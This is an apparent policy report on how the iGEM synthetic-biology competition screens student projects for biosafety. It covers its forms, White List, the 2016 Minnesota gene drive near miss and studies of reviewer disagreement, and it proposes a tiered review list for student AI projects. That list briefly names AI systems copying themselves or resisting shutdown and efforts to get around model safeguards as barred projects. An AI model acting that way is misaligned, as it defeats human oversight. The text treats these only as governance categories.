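The standard forms of 2013 let the organisers count details that were hard to extract from free text, such as the risk groups of the organisms teams used. Risk groups run from 1, for organisms unlikely to cause disease in healthy people, to 4, for the most dangerous. According to iGEM's history, 90% of teams reported a host organism in group 1 and the other 10% reported one in group 2. The genes that teams put into these hosts were more varied. For coding regions, the history's figures are 55% from group 1 organisms, 31% from group 2 and 2% from group 3. A single gene from a group 2 organism is often harmless, but a reviewer would want to know which gene it is, and would not find out from a team that wrote only about its harmless host strain.

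### Teams that still break the rules

Every team now fills in a form, but Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2022) write in *iGEM and Gene Drives* that many teams do not know iGEM's rules or do not follow them. They add that some teams each year are still unfamiliar with the safety rules, despite repeated revisions and active outreach. They give no percentage, and "many" and "some" could mean very different numbers among 400 teams. But several of them helped run the programme and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failures. Frequent rule-breaking would also fit with iGEM's yearly turnover.

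iGEM requires teams to report their own work in restricted categories, but a team cannot be expected to report breaking a rule it does not know. iGEM therefore does not rely entirely on this self-declaration. The safety form also asks for a general description of the project, and reviewers check the team's wiki, so they may notice restricted work that the students did not recognise.

It is hard to find out how often iGEM punishes teams, and its wording on penalties has varied. In 2012, iGEM warned that teams "may be disqualified" if they did not show that their projects were safe. A 2021 iGEM page says only that missing a required deliverable may affect a team's chances of medals and prizes. *Safety*, a page on iGEM's main website in January 2022, states that breaking safety policies or failing to provide safety information will "rapidly lead to disqualification". The Public Health Agency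 of Canada, whose Centre for Biosecurity has long had a place on the safety committee, reports that committee members take disciplinary action at the Jamboree over problems that judges flag, so penalties of some kind happen. But iGEM's 2023 history names more than twenty teams that it honoured for safety and none that it disqualified.

To be kind to students, iGEM could publish a yearly count of late forms, disqualifications and reinstatements without naming anyone. Keeping these numbers private makes the penalty less useful, because a new team cannot learn from a disqualification it never hears about.

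### Writing for the judges

Rewards also encourage teams to do whatever earns the reward. In its 2021 judging guidance, iGEM wrote that teams should know how judges would evaluate them, but that it did not want to "teach to the test", so its scale for judges uses words, from "Amazing!" down to "Absent". Teams still study how they will be judged. The UH guide tells students that judges read the wiki and that "if it isn't on the wiki, it doesn't count".

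That is sound advice for winning medals, but it favours safety work that looks good on a web page, such as a genetic off-switch or an interview with a regulator. A student who talks the team out of a risky experiment has little to display, and one who reports a spill may worry that it will make the team look careless. iGEM can reduce this problem by asking about mistakes in the safety form, which biosafety professionals read, and keeping the answers from the judges. Students would also need a clear promise about which mistakes they can report without penalty.

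*Going synthetic*, Cockerton's ethnography of two research groups that took part in 2009, is harsher. Cockerton calls the competition a feat of social engineering that "educates and indoctrinates" the next generation of researchers. Cockerton is criticizing how the field recruits and shapes its members, and safety is only part of that. Still, a student can learn to write an acceptable paragraph about risk without learning to notice risks. The gold criterion for human practices partly addresses this problem, because a team must provide evidence that it changed its plans.

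Teams also have a reason to take safety seriously that does not depend on judges. McNamara, Lightfoot and colleagues (2014) argue in *Designing Safety Policies to Meet Evolving Needs* that stronger safety policies ultimately expand the range of projects iGEM can accept. The White List covers what teams may use without asking, and a team that wants to use something else can get permission by making a convincing case. An ambitious team may care more about being allowed to do its project than about winning a medal.

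### Does iGEM itself treat safety as a priority?

Students also pick up priorities from how an organisation presents itself. In the early 2020s, an outside critic had heard iGEM recommended to people worried about biosecurity but found very little about the subject on its new main website. iGEM's vision statement emphasised enabling people everywhere to develop synthetic biology. The critic found the safety staff's published work reassuring but doubted that it represented the whole organisation, and acknowledged that the problem might be marketing.

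Part of the explanation is that iGEM was moving to new websites in 2022, and the old one had a long safety page with the rules, the review process and past commendations. iGEM also promoted this work to specialists. Bao, for example, told a Biological Weapons Convention meeting in 2023 that the medal criteria included responsibility. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019) credits iGEM's safety and human practices programmes with educating thousands of young scientists about security, although that reflects how many students the programmes reached more than what the students learned.

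iGEM has spent fifteen years tightening its safety forms, which few student competitions have done, and this answers the charge that it neglected safety. The record is less reassuring about the organisation as a whole. On its old safety page, iGEM thanks Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, for a "vital contribution" that let it expand its safety work. That work could shrink if the funder loses interest. Wide access is still compatible with safety, because beginners who enter iGEM have to fill in its forms, while those who work alone may never be asked about safety.

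### What an organiser without medals could use

Admission is probably the best substitute, because everyone who enters wants it and the organiser can withhold it before the event. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) uses admission this way in its ChemE Cube student contest. Under AIChE's *2025 ChemE Cube Safety Rules* (2025), teams submit an engineering documentation package about a month before the event and get feedback on it. Teams that miss the deadline are excluded. At the event, teams bring the package, the reviewer's comments and a form recording their changes, and a compliance auditor questions them in a live safety review. They must pass both stages to compete. An AI hackathon could use a much shorter version, with a few questions that entrants must answer before the organiser confirms their place.

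Withholding prize money is easier but influences fewer people. A team that does not expect to win has little to lose, and it can put its code online without a prize.

*Computing credits* suit AI projects better, since many students need them from the start. An organiser can release a small amount for early tests and the rest once someone has read the team's plan, much as a research funder pays a grant in stages. A team that owns its hardware or has another sponsor can avoid this review.

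Academics care a great deal about publication, and a workshop can reject a paper that doesn't discuss the risks. But the workshop decides after the authors have trained the model. Unless they knew about this requirement when they planned the work, they will write their answers as the Uppsala students did.

A platform has some control over people it has never met because it can choose which projects to host. *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* describes JOGL, an open-science platform that turned away at least one project for falling outside its biosafety board's ethical limits. Participants disagreed about whether the board should only advise on projects or have to approve them, and some board members and leaders doubted that the guidelines had helped individual projects. A platform would do better to decide what powers its board has before a difficult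 proposal arrives. A site that hosts AI models can also refuse one, although the developer may be able to upload it elsewhere.

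## Deciding which projects need approval, and the gene drive iGEM missed

An organiser who can reject projects still has to choose which ones to examine. The volunteers on iGEM's Safety and Security Committee can't discuss every project, so iGEM publishes a White List of organisms, parts and activities that teams may use without asking. For most other things, a team submits a form called a Check-In and waits for an answer. This works well for ordinary projects, but it failed in 2016, when students tried to build a gene drive in harmless yeast. The committee had discussed gene drives a year earlier but had not yet written a rule for them.

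### How the White List and the Check-In work

A team first looks up everything it plans to handle in the laboratory. The table below simplifies iGEM's *White List* (2021) and adds bans from its *Safety Policies* (2021) on releasing engineered organisms and on testing products on people.

| | Go ahead | Send a Check-In first | Banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | Most Risk Group 1 microorganisms, certified human cell lines, a few standard laboratory plants and worms | Risk Group 2 microorganisms, spore-forming fungi, most animals, anything from an unusual supplier | Risk Groups 3 and 4 |
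| Parts | Most parts in iGEM's registry, and most genes from animals, plants and Risk Group 1 or 2 microorganisms | Parts with a red flag in the registry, parts from Risk Group 3, toxins, genes that help a microbe cause disease | Parts from Risk Group 4 |
| Activities | Anything the list does not mention | Work with human samples, gene drives, experiments that could make a microbe more harmful or more resistant to drugs | Release outside the laboratory, testing on people |

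If everything a team plans to use is in the "go ahead" column, the team can start work, though it still fills in the general safety form. Otherwise it submits a Check-In describing the organism or part, the risks and the precautions. iGEM (2019) let teams begin once the committee had approved the Check-In by email. The Check-In requirement covers everything a team handles, including an organism it uses only to test a detector or extract DNA. Teams that want to use vertebrates, or certain invertebrates such as octopuses, fill in another form to explain why they need animals and how they will use as few as possible. A team whose organism is banned gets advice on finding a safer substitute.

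Some of the smaller rules would be easy for another organiser to copy. Students who are unsure can email a question or send a Check-In, since the form is short. iGEM may add items to the White List during a season but does not remove any until after the Jamboree, so an organism permitted in April will still be permitted in August. A team continuing last year's approved work has to ask again, but it can copy its old answers if nothing has changed. iGEM's *Check In* (2017) told even teams that used only White List items to ask their university about the project.

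The list saves a lot of reviewing, because most teams use a host organism from Risk Group 1. It probably also makes projects safer before anyone reviews them. A student choosing between two bacteria that would work equally well has a good reason to pick the one they can use without filling out a form and waiting.

Teams need permission to use an organism or part that isn't on the list, but not to carry out an activity that isn't on it. This is understandable, since a committee can name the organisms that students commonly use but could never name every harmless thing to do with them. However, a team can then do something new with a familiar organism without needing permission, unless the committee has already thought of the danger.

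### An export list and a close relative

Lists of materials have problems too, as a team from a European university found in 2018. The students wanted to use a bacterial part that helps secrete proteins, which a Canadian company sold inside a harmless laboratory strain. The students told iGEM that the part came from a bacterium on the control list of the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate their export rules for dangerous pathogens and related equipment. Member countries require a licence to export a listed bacterium.

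*The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity* reports that the safety question was fairly easy, and that both iGEM's committee and the university approved the work. The export question was harder. In the Check-In, the students named a different bacterium from the one in their first message. When the committee asked about this, the students realised they wanted the part from a close relative that was not on the control list.

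However, the controls also covered genes "specific to" a listed bacterium that could "endow or enhance pathogenicity". Committee members found in the literature that the part was connected with disease and did the same job in both bacteria. It was unclear whether a gene shared by a listed and an unlisted bacterium counts as specific to the listed one, and Canada's Centre for Biosecurity could not say either. The Centre suggested that the supplier apply for a licence or that the students ask the foreign ministry for an advisory opinion, but either might have taken longer than the competition. The students found another supplier for which the question did not arise, so it was left unresolved. iGEM later took the case to the Australia Group.

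The trouble comes from listing genes by the species they came from. Such a list is sometimes wrong because related species share many of their genes. iGEM's White List partly avoids this by also sorting genes by what they do, so a gene that helps a microbe cause disease needs a Check-In even if it comes from an otherwise acceptable species. But checking function takes longer and makes more work for both students and reviewers. Anyone can look up a species name in a minute, whereas the committee had to do a literature review to find out what this part did.

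### The Minnesota gene drive

When organisms reproduce sexually, a parent usually passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A *gene drive* is a genetic system that raises that share, in some designs to nearly all of them. The gene can then spread through a population even if it doesn't help the organism. Researchers hope to use gene drives against invasive species and the mosquitoes that carry malaria. But a gene drive's ability to spread also makes an escape more serious than with most engineered organisms, since a few individuals could change a wild population for generations and across borders.

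In spring 2016 some undergraduates at the University of Minnesota read a paper on gene drives from the Harvard geneticist George Church's laboratory. According to *College students almost engineer controversial gene drive* (Swetlitz, 2016), they found it "super cool" but also worried about the dangers. They decided to build a gene drive in yeast and a "recovery drive" to undo its effects. The yeast would turn red when the gene drive worked and return to its normal colour when the recovery drive did.

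As precautions, the Minnesota iGEM students chose a strain of yeast that needs four nutrients from the laboratory to survive, and planned to keep a key component of the drive on a separate piece of DNA so that the whole system could not spread to all the offspring. They also wore gloves and sterilised their waste. They wrote plainly on their safety page, *Team:Minnesota/Safety* (2016), that escaped yeast might change other populations "in unintended ways", and the project's title included "Gene Drives".

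The Minnesota team did not succeed in making a gene drive. Its project abstract says the team "created both a gene drive and recovery drive", but its *Team:Minnesota/Results* (2016) page reports only one successfully cloned part of the recovery drive. Swetlitz reports slightly more progress, with two of the recovery drive's three parts assembled but none of the gene drive. The main obstacle was contamination in the team's water, which destroyed the DNA they were trying to copy, and no safety check had slowed them down.

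Millett and colleagues explain how the project got through. The team filled in its general safety form, and a certified biorisk professional who reviewed it did not flag anything. Many such professionals had probably not heard of gene drives in June 2016. iGEM also relied on the university, but its biosafety office had no requirement to report gene drives and did not know about the project. Nor did the students use any of the six things that would have triggered closer screening:

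- select agents, the pathogens and toxins that United States law controls most strictly
- anything under export controls
- parts from pathogens
- any of seven "experiments of concern", categories of pathogen research that the US National Research Council had drawn up in 2004
- exotic plants or animals
- exotic microbes or traditional invasive organisms

All six are sensible things to look for, and they mostly concern dangerous materials or organisms in the wrong place. iGEM's *What is Safety* (2016) similarly warned students about toxins and red-flagged parts. Baker's yeast is about as harmless as a laboratory organism gets, and a gene drive is dangerous because of what it does to inheritance.

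Accounts differ on when iGEM found out. Millett and colleagues write that iGEM did not realise what the team was doing until the students arrived at the Jamboree to present. But Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at MIT who co-chaired the safety committee, told Swetlitz in 2016 that safety officials had learned of the project from the team's wiki beforehand and had seen no immediate danger. The difference is odd because Oye also co-wrote the later paper. Perhaps someone on the committee read the wiki shortly before the event and didn't pass the news on. Either way, the students were surprised by the attention they got in Boston, so nobody seems to have raised the subject with them while they were designing the drive.

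Accounts of a private safety meeting in September 2015 also differ. Oye remembered an exploratory discussion of gene drives with no formal decision. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist and gene drive expert who attended as an adviser, remembered an agreement that iGEM would not allow them. Nobody told the Minnesota students about any such agreement.

iGEM had thought that it had several years to write a policy. Millett and colleagues emphasise how fast the technology moved, with only 11 months between a key paper on gene drives in yeast and the student project. That count starts from the paper's journal publication in late 2015. Swetlitz writes that the first paper on this kind of drive in yeast was already eight months old at the September meeting, which probably refers to an earlier version posted online. From that date, iGEM had about 21 months. The speed of the science therefore explains only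 part of the failure. The committee had spotted the right technology in good time and then told nobody to look out for it.

A one-sentence notice after the 2015 meeting, asking any team considering a gene drive to get in touch, would have taken almost no effort. These students would probably have responded, because they were open about the risks and wanted to reduce them.

Esvelt did not consider the project dangerous, but iGEM calls it a near miss. The term fits because the review failed, whether or not this particular yeast could have caused harm.

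### A rule that begins with "no"

On 30 October 2016, the Minnesota students presented to an audience of hundreds, and Oye was among those who questioned them about safety. He wanted to check that they knew what they were doing and to show the other students that "this is something you don't screw around with". Kathryn Almquist, a sophomore on the team, later said she was relieved that they had not finished the drive, because they were perhaps not experienced enough to handle it.

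Committee members drafted a policy during the Jamboree. Leading gene drive researchers reviewed it, iGEM adopted it within days, and it became public in February 2017. The earlier discussions helped because the committee already knew the main issues and whom to call. There were no national rules specific to gene drives, so the committee borrowed laboratory safeguards from a 2015 *Science* article by gene drive researchers.

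Under the policy, teams may not work on gene drives unless the committee makes an exception. To get one, they must show that the project is safe, that they are following the published safeguards, and that nothing will leave the laboratory. They may order only DNA that the supplier has screened, and they cannot put a complete working drive into the registry as a single part. The students and their faculty adviser must also join a call with outside experts, including at least one scientist who has run gene drive research and one current or former regulator. The committee considers the experts' recommendations before it decides.

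Millett and colleagues call this a "no, but" rule. It is less strict than iGEM's bans on environmental release and human experimentation, but stricter than a "yes, but" rule, such as the one that lets teams carry out surveys and interviews if they meet certain conditions. The wording matters because it determines who has to persuade whom. Under a "yes, but" rule, an uneasy reviewer has to find a reason to object, and in 2016 a qualified reviewer looked at a gene drive project and found none.

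By then, community laboratories had set their own rules. BioCurious in Silicon Valley required its safety committee to approve every project, and a board member told Swetlitz that a gene drive would need "a long conversation". Open Bio Labs in Virginia banned gene drives. Either policy is reasonable for a small lab. Case-by-case approval is much harder with hundreds of teams, and a ban would have ruled out safety research like the Minnesota recovery drive.

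So far, though, "no, but" has worked much like a ban. No team had obtained an exception by early 2022, and Millett and colleagues acknowledge that the extra paperwork may put students off. For gene drives, screening seems to have narrowed the range of acceptable projects, contrary to the argument in *Designing Safety Policies to Meet Evolving Needs*. That is a drawback, though it may be the right result for undergraduates with one summer.

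### Defining what needs permission

A rule against gene drives needs a definition that a second-year student can apply. iGEM's 2017 definition applied when a team put Cas9 (an enzyme that cuts DNA at a chosen place) or a similar enzyme into the genome of an organism that can reproduce sexually. It then added "and/or the use of a drive to impact the progeny", which students could apply only if they already knew what a drive was.

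Three teams in 2017 and another three in 2018 told iGEM they were working on gene drives, but the committee found that none of them were. Some were inserting an enzyme at random places in the genome, but a gene drive has to go at a specific site. Others were working with body cells, which do not pass their genes on to offspring.

Millett and colleagues treat these mistakes as a limitation of a function-based definition, which describes what a thing does rather than how it is made. That explanation is hard to accept because most of the 2017 text describes a technique. A student who had put Cas9 into human cells could reasonably have concluded from it that the rule applied. With a definition based on inheritance, the same student would have seen that cells with no offspring were not the concern.

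The redraft for 2019 starts with the function of a gene drive, which is to "bias the inheritance frequency of a genetic marker in an organism's progeny". It then describes the usual techniques and excludes random insertion and body cells that cannot reproduce sexually. While writing up the case, Millett and colleagues noticed that readers might take the techniques as a complete list, so iGEM made clear that the definition was "not limited to" them. Otherwise, a team with a new way of biasing inheritance could have argued that the rule did not cover it.

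In November 2018 the committee finished the new definition and posted it on the existing website rather than waiting for the next season's, because teams often start planning as soon as a season ends. Posting it early helped students, who need to know a rule before they become attached to an idea. It also means the archived 2018 policy page from iGEM shows the 2019 definition, which can mislead historians.

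### What it means that nobody has declared a gene drive

After the 2019 redraft, the number of teams declaring gene drive projects fell to zero and was still zero when Millett and colleagues published in February 2022. They also report that no team had done gene drive research in the competition since the Minnesota project. The policy may well have discouraged it, since iGEM now raises gene drives in training and in early conversations with teams.

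But iGEM knows of only one attempt before the policy existed, so a few years without another would not be surprising even if the policy had no effect. Some teams may also have worked on a gene drive without declaring it, either because they did not recognise it as one or because they chose not to mention it. The possible number of such teams depends on how often iGEM would notice one.

Reviewers check project descriptions and wikis, and staff may also hear about risky plans at optional workshops. More recently, iGEM has made teams' final safety forms public and asked judges to report any suspected breach of the rules.

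These checks are less independent than they look. In 2016 a professional read the Minnesota form and the wiki was online, but the project still went ahead because each check depended on someone recognising a gene drive and knowing that it mattered. The White List now has an entry to remind reviewers about gene drives, but all the checks could still fail at once on the next unfamiliar technology.

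The six mistaken declarations were useful because they showed that some students had read the policy and were willing to come forward. iGEM lost that evidence when it clarified the definition. An organiser could get it back by asking on the form whether a project comes close to a restricted category and, if so, why the team thinks it falls outside. Each year, a few students would write a sentence about Cas9 in human cells, which would show the organiser that students were still reading the policy and coming forward.

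### Borrowed lists and missing AI rules

Other student contests face the same choice between listing materials and listing results. The International Directed Evolution Competition (iDEC), which is newer than iGEM, has a similar safety form and whitelist. In directed evolution, researchers make many variants of a gene or organism, keep those that do a task best, and repeat. It is hard to judge the safety of this work from a list of permitted materials, because a team can start with something harmless and not know exactly what it will end up with. The form therefore needs a question about what the team is selecting for.

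The Society for Science, which runs a large international science fair for school students, has such a rule. In projects on antibiotic-resistant infections, its *PHBA Rules* prohibit students from "designing or selecting for" organisms that resist several drugs. Students can understand this rule without looking up a species.

iGEM's most recent change makes approval simpler for younger students. In its judging handbook, iGEM (2025) restricts high school teams to the White List, so they can no longer use anything that requires a Check-In or an animal use form. This saves reviewers' time and suits beginners, although a talented school team with a good laboratory loses the chance to make its case.

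The handbook's safety section has no rule about AI models or biological design tools, and it is unclear whether iGEM set one elsewhere for 2026. The 2021 White List does not mention them either. It lets teams use most proteins from animals, plants and low-risk microbes, but a protein designed by an AI tool may not come from any organism. A strict reading of the list would require a Check-In for such a protein, since it is an unlisted part. But a team that trained and published the design tool without doing any lab work would be carrying out an unlisted activity and would need no permission, even though the tool could matter far more than the protein because other people can use it to design thousands more.

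The science fair's new AI rule is about honest authorship. Society for Science's *Final Changes for 2026-2027* requires students to cite any AI they use and bars them from having it write their research plan, abstract or poster. Students who build their own AI systems need other rules for those systems.

### A three-tier list for student AI projects

iGEM describes its own system as graduated, with a few prohibited activities, closer scrutiny for some others, and lighter oversight for most projects. The suggested list below applies the same grades to AI. No contest has tried it, and an organiser should expect to revise it as iGEM did.

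| What the finished system can do | Go ahead | Ask first | Not in this programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biology | Explain textbook material, sort images, analyse data from harmless organisms | Propose new or altered proteins or genomes, or guide someone through laboratory work | Predict or design changes that make a pathogen or toxin more harmful |
| Find flaws in software | Check the team's own code | Find or exploit flaws in a practice system that is cut off from the internet | Attack a system whose owner has not agreed |
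| Act without a person approving each step | Act inside a closed test environment | Send messages, spend money or change files through real accounts | Copy itself to other machines, or resist being switched off |
| Affect its users or the people in its data | Teach, entertain or summarise | Give advice on health, law or a personal crisis, or infer sensitive facts about people | Track or impersonate a real person without consent |
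| Change how another model's safeguards work | Measure how often a model refuses requests | Look for ways around a safeguard, or retrain a model in a way that may weaken one | Distribute a tool for removing safeguards |

Anything not on the list can go ahead unless its effects could spread beyond the people who agreed to take part, or would be hard to undo. In those cases, the team should ask first. The exception comes from the Minnesota team's project, which used yeast and a few unflagged parts. These would have passed any list of dangerous materials, but the students had already written on their safety page that their yeast might affect other populations.

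The list asks what the team wants the system to do and what else it could plausibly be good at. It leaves out model names because they go out of date within months, and model sizes because a small model with specialised training can do things in its field that a much larger chatbot can't. Anyone can check a model's size, though, while ability is hard to measure, particularly in biology, where finding out whether a design works may require a laboratory. Wang, Huot and colleagues (2025) propose a "capability-oriented framework" for systems that combine AI with laboratory biology, and also identify problems in evaluating biological outputs. A student team cannot solve those problems quickly, but the two questions are enough for the list's purposes.

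The list also needs an exclusion, or teams will make the same mistaken declarations as they did under the 2017 gene drive policy. Almost any student app that uses a general-purpose chatbot "can" discuss laboratory work or give health advice. Teams should count only what their project adds, such as training data, tools, access to accounts or fewer safeguards. Using a commercial model with its usual safeguards does not need permission unless the team is building the project for one of the uses in the "ask first" column.

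A chatbot that quizzes students on their lecture notes can go ahead. A model that suggests more heat-stable versions of an industrial enzyme goes to a reviewer, who would ask what data the team will train it on and whether it would work equally well on toxins. If the answers are reassuring, the team can probably start the same day. An agent that looks for security holes in any website a user types in is not allowed, but the team can change the target to a practice server and ask again, much as iGEM advises teams to find a safer organism.

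For safety research on something in the last column, an organiser could use a "no, but" rule. A team that wants to test defences against a tool for removing safeguards might get an exception if it has a supervisor, talks to someone who has done similar work, and agrees in advance on what it will not publish. Weekend events rarely allow time for this, so the answer will usually be no.

Before publishing the list, the organiser should try it on last year's projects. If half of them fall in the "ask first" column, the reviewers will not keep up, so the entries need narrowing. If none do, the organiser could ask a few people who know the projects well which one worried them most, and check why the list didn't flag it.

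## Reviewing projects when experts are few and disagree

Telling students to ask first creates work for the people who must answer them. According to Millett and colleagues, every iGEM team completes a safety form twice a season. With 400 teams, reading all 800 forms at half an hour each would take about 400 hours, not counting Check-Ins. Having a panel of five read every form would take 2,000 hours. Few people are qualified to do this work, and those who are can reach very different conclusions about the same project.

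### Who reads an iGEM project

Each team first identifies the hazards in its project and plans how to manage them. Certified biorisk professionals, who work through a commercial partner, then read every team's form and look for hazards the students have missed. They do this around the start of laboratory work and again, according to *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity*, when most teams have finished in the laboratory and are starting to share their results. The later reading can still affect what a team publishes, though it can't prevent a laboratory accident. A different company uses software to check the genetic parts.

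Any substantive concern goes to the Safety and Security Committee. iGEM says the committee includes current and former regulators and specialists in laboratory safety, environmental safety and science policy. The Public Health Agency of Canada reports that members also read some forms themselves. David Gillum, a biosafety professional who has served on the committee since 2015, describes reading forms as part of the job and says projects became more sophisticated as the competition grew.

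Check-Ins go directly to the committee. In 2019, iGEM expected to answer most of them within a few days and told teams to send an email if they had heard nothing after a week. Other organisers should do the same, because students who don't know when an answer will come are tempted to start without it.

This chain saves the committee time because the committee mostly sees cases that someone has already picked out. But it may never hear about a hazard the first reader doesn't recognise, as happened with the gene drive in 2016.

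iGEM is also careful about what its approval means. By approving a team's forms, iGEM (2018) explains, the committee only confirms that the team may take part in the competition. It "cannot certify that your project is completely safe", and even a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* carries some risk. Nor can it certify that a project complies with university rules, national law or international treaties. iGEM's *Safety and Security Roles* (2021) repeats the point about legal compliance and makes the team's instructors responsible for it.

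This wording protects iGEM, but it is also accurate, because someone reading a form in another country can't see whether the students close the lid of the centrifuge. Students may still treat an approval email as proof that their project is safe, so the email should state this limit. iGEM can leave local safety to universities because its teams usually belong to one, with a biosafety office and a named instructor. If an AI contest's entrants have no institution behind them, borrowing the disclaimer could leave nobody responsible for safety.

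### Eighteen experts, four projects

*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) tested how much reviewers agree. Between July and November 2021, the researchers recruited 18 people with experience reviewing risky biology and 49 recent iGEM students. Because Alexanian worked for iGEM, they had access to real projects and to people who had reviewed them.

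The task was to judge whether four past iGEM projects were dual-use research of concern. The United States government defines this as research whose results someone could misuse, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to things like public health, agriculture or national security. The researchers chose projects that had worried people but would not have required review under official policy, because none involved a listed pathogen, toxin or type of experiment.

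| Project | What the team wanted to do | Why it raised concern | Experts who would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect vectors | Use insects to spread a virus that protects crops from bacteria | Someone might spread harmful viruses in a similar way | 2 of 8 |
| New amino acids | Build proteins from components that cells do not normally use | The methods might help someone make new toxins | None |
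| Immune escape | Make a fungus better at killing cockroaches | The methods might make other pathogens more harmful | None |
| Psilocybin | Produce a psychedelic drug cheaply for medical research | People might steal it or make it illegally | 1 of 8 |

For each project, participants read four to eight pages condensed from the team's safety form, without seeing what iGEM had decided. They answered questions adapted from a US government guide about possible harms and benefits, and rated the overall risk from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Then they considered eight ways of managing the risk, from extra training to stopping the project. Most participants assessed only some of the projects, so each project had 8 to 11 expert ratings and 27 to 30 student ratings.

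On two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five possible scores. The experts disagreed even more about what share of current synthetic biology could be dual-use research of concern, with answers from 3% to 100%. These experienced reviewers were probably using different definitions rather than disagreeing that much about the facts. Some likely counted any research that someone could conceivably misuse, while others counted only research that might realistically lead to a disaster.

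Greene and colleagues expected experts' ratings to vary less than students' because experts share a body of knowledge, but found no evidence of this. With so few experts per project, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, the result is worrying for anyone who assumes that professional reviewers will agree. The experts were also no more confident in their ratings than the students.

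The experts saw less risk than the students did, with a mean rating of 2.32 against 2.93. This is a little surprising, because 29% of the students but none of the experts thought synthetic biologists were generally too cautious. Much of the gap comes from the psilocybin project, which had a mean rating of 1.80 from experts and 3.50 from students. Greene and colleagues suggest that the groups may have disagreed about whether making an illegal drug counts as a dual-use problem. If so, a sentence in the instructions saying whether it does would have removed much of the disagreement.

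The cockroach project got the lowest risk ratings, and no expert wanted to stop it. Yet iGEM considers it a near miss and tightened its policies in 2019 as a result. iGEM may have overreacted, or it may have worried mainly that its review had failed, regardless of how dangerous this fungus was. But the experts also relied on a summary of the team's own form, and the team had built in a genetic off-switch without addressing misuse. Reviewers who learn about a project only from the team may miss the same risks the team missed.

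The students rated each project twice, once after reading about it and again after answering the questions about harms and benefits. Their average rating hardly changed (p = .83, meaning that chance alone would usually produce a bigger shift). This suggests that a longer form may not make students reconsider, but the test compared averages, so it would have missed students who changed their minds in opposite directions. The experts rated projects only once, so the result doesn't show whether the questions help them.

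Greene and colleagues give several reasons why real reviews may be more consistent than those in their study. Their participants worked alone, while real panels discuss a project and pool what they know. The four projects were borderline cases, and reviewers would presumably agree more about obviously safe or dangerous ones. Participants also couldn't question the teams, and several complained that they had too little information. Language or culture may explain part of the gap between experts and students, since all the experts came from the United States, Canada or Europe, while the students came from every inhabited continent except Australia.

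These are good reasons not to apply the figures to a whole iGEM season, where most projects are routine. But the borderline projects are the ones that need a panel, and the study is probably a fair guide to what reviewers think of them before discussion.

### How often a panel would miss an objection

US policy requires institutions to review possible dual-use research of concern in groups of at least five. Greene and colleagues calculated how often such a group would contain nobody who wanted to stop a project. If a quarter of all experts would stop the insect project, as 2 of 8 did in the study, the chance that five experts picked at random all think it should continue is

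(6/8)⁵ ≈ 24%.

For the psilocybin project, where 1 of 8 would have stopped it, the chance is

(7/8)⁵ ≈ 51%.

About half the panels would discuss the psilocybin project without hearing from anyone who thought it should end. Discussion is unlikely to supply the missing view, because people who already agree tend to become more certain as they talk.

A small programme with only one or two reviewers is more likely to miss an objection. A single reviewer would miss the objection to the insect project 75% of the time, and a pair would miss it 56% of the time. To have a 90% chance of including at least one objector, an organiser would need about 8 reviewers for the insect project and 18 for the psilocybin project, which is as many experts as the whole study had.

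These percentages are rough because they come from only eight experts. The true share who would stop the insect project could easily be 10% or 40%, and the chance that a panel includes none of them would then be 59% or 8%. Real panels also aren't chosen at random, and an organiser can deliberately invite someone who tends to worry. Nobody knows whether the objectors were right. Still, the calculation shows how two careful panels could treat the same project differently without either making a mistake.

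### How much of the agreement is chance

When two experts assessed the same project, they agreed, on average, about roughly five of the eight ways of managing its risk, or 60%, either both recommending an option or both leaving it out. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, so the figure is less impressive than it looks.

Greene and colleagues do not compare the experts' agreement with chance, but their figures allow a rough comparison. The average expert recommended 2.43 of the eight measures, or about 30%. If each expert had picked measures at random at that rate, two experts would both recommend a given measure about 9% of the time (0.304²) and both leave it out about 48% of the time (0.696²). They would agree about 58% of the time, almost as often as the real experts did.

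This calculation ignores that experts chose some measures much more often than others. They rarely wanted to modify or stop a project, and they agreed about those two measures 81% of the time, compared with 53% for the other six. Accounting for this makes the experts' agreement look slightly worse relative to chance. If experts chose at random, picking each of those two measures about 11% of the time would produce 81% agreement. To keep the overall average at 2.43 measures, they would have to pick each of the other six about 37% of the time, which would produce 53% agreement, the same as in the study.

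The experts agreed that a project rarely needs to be stopped. They also agreed about some particular cases. For example, more than 80% of recommendations for the psilocybin project included better security. Beyond that, reading the same pages seems to have done little to make their advice more similar. The figures also don't show how strongly the experts felt, because Greene and colleagues reduced four possible answers to yes or no. An expert who thought a team should "seriously consider" more training counts the same as one who thought the team should not continue without it.

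### Turning opinions into a decision

Greene and colleagues recommend that reviewers first assess a project privately, then each share their full view before any discussion. Otherwise, a group tends to settle on the first opinion it hears or on that of its most senior member. This advice comes from general research on group decisions, and they suggest studying its effects on biosafety committees. But following it takes almost no effort, particularly for volunteers in different time zones, who can email a rating and a few sentences before a call.

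Whoever collects the ratings should look at the highest one as well as the average. On a five-point scale, four ratings of 1 and one of 5 average 1.8, which is lower than if all five reviewers had chosen 2. The reviewer who gave the 5 may have misunderstood the project or may be the only one who knows the relevant literature, and it takes a short conversation to find out which.

Greene and colleagues want review forms to ask what exactly could be harmed and how, because reviewers have little to discuss if they see only a number. If a reviewer just gives a 4 out of 5 to the student model that suggests more heat-stable versions of an industrial enzyme, the team can only protest. If the reviewer writes that the model might work equally well on toxins because the team trained it on every public protein, the team can test that claim or retrain the model on fewer proteins. Other reviewers can also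 see whether they disagree about how the harm would happen or about how much risk is acceptable. More information can settle the first kind of disagreement, but often not the second.

A detailed written account of how a project could cause harm could itself be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Reviewers should describe the route to harm only as precisely as the decision requires, and the organiser should keep the reviewers' notes apart from anything the team will publish. iGEM makes teams' final safety forms public, so the notes should not go in them.

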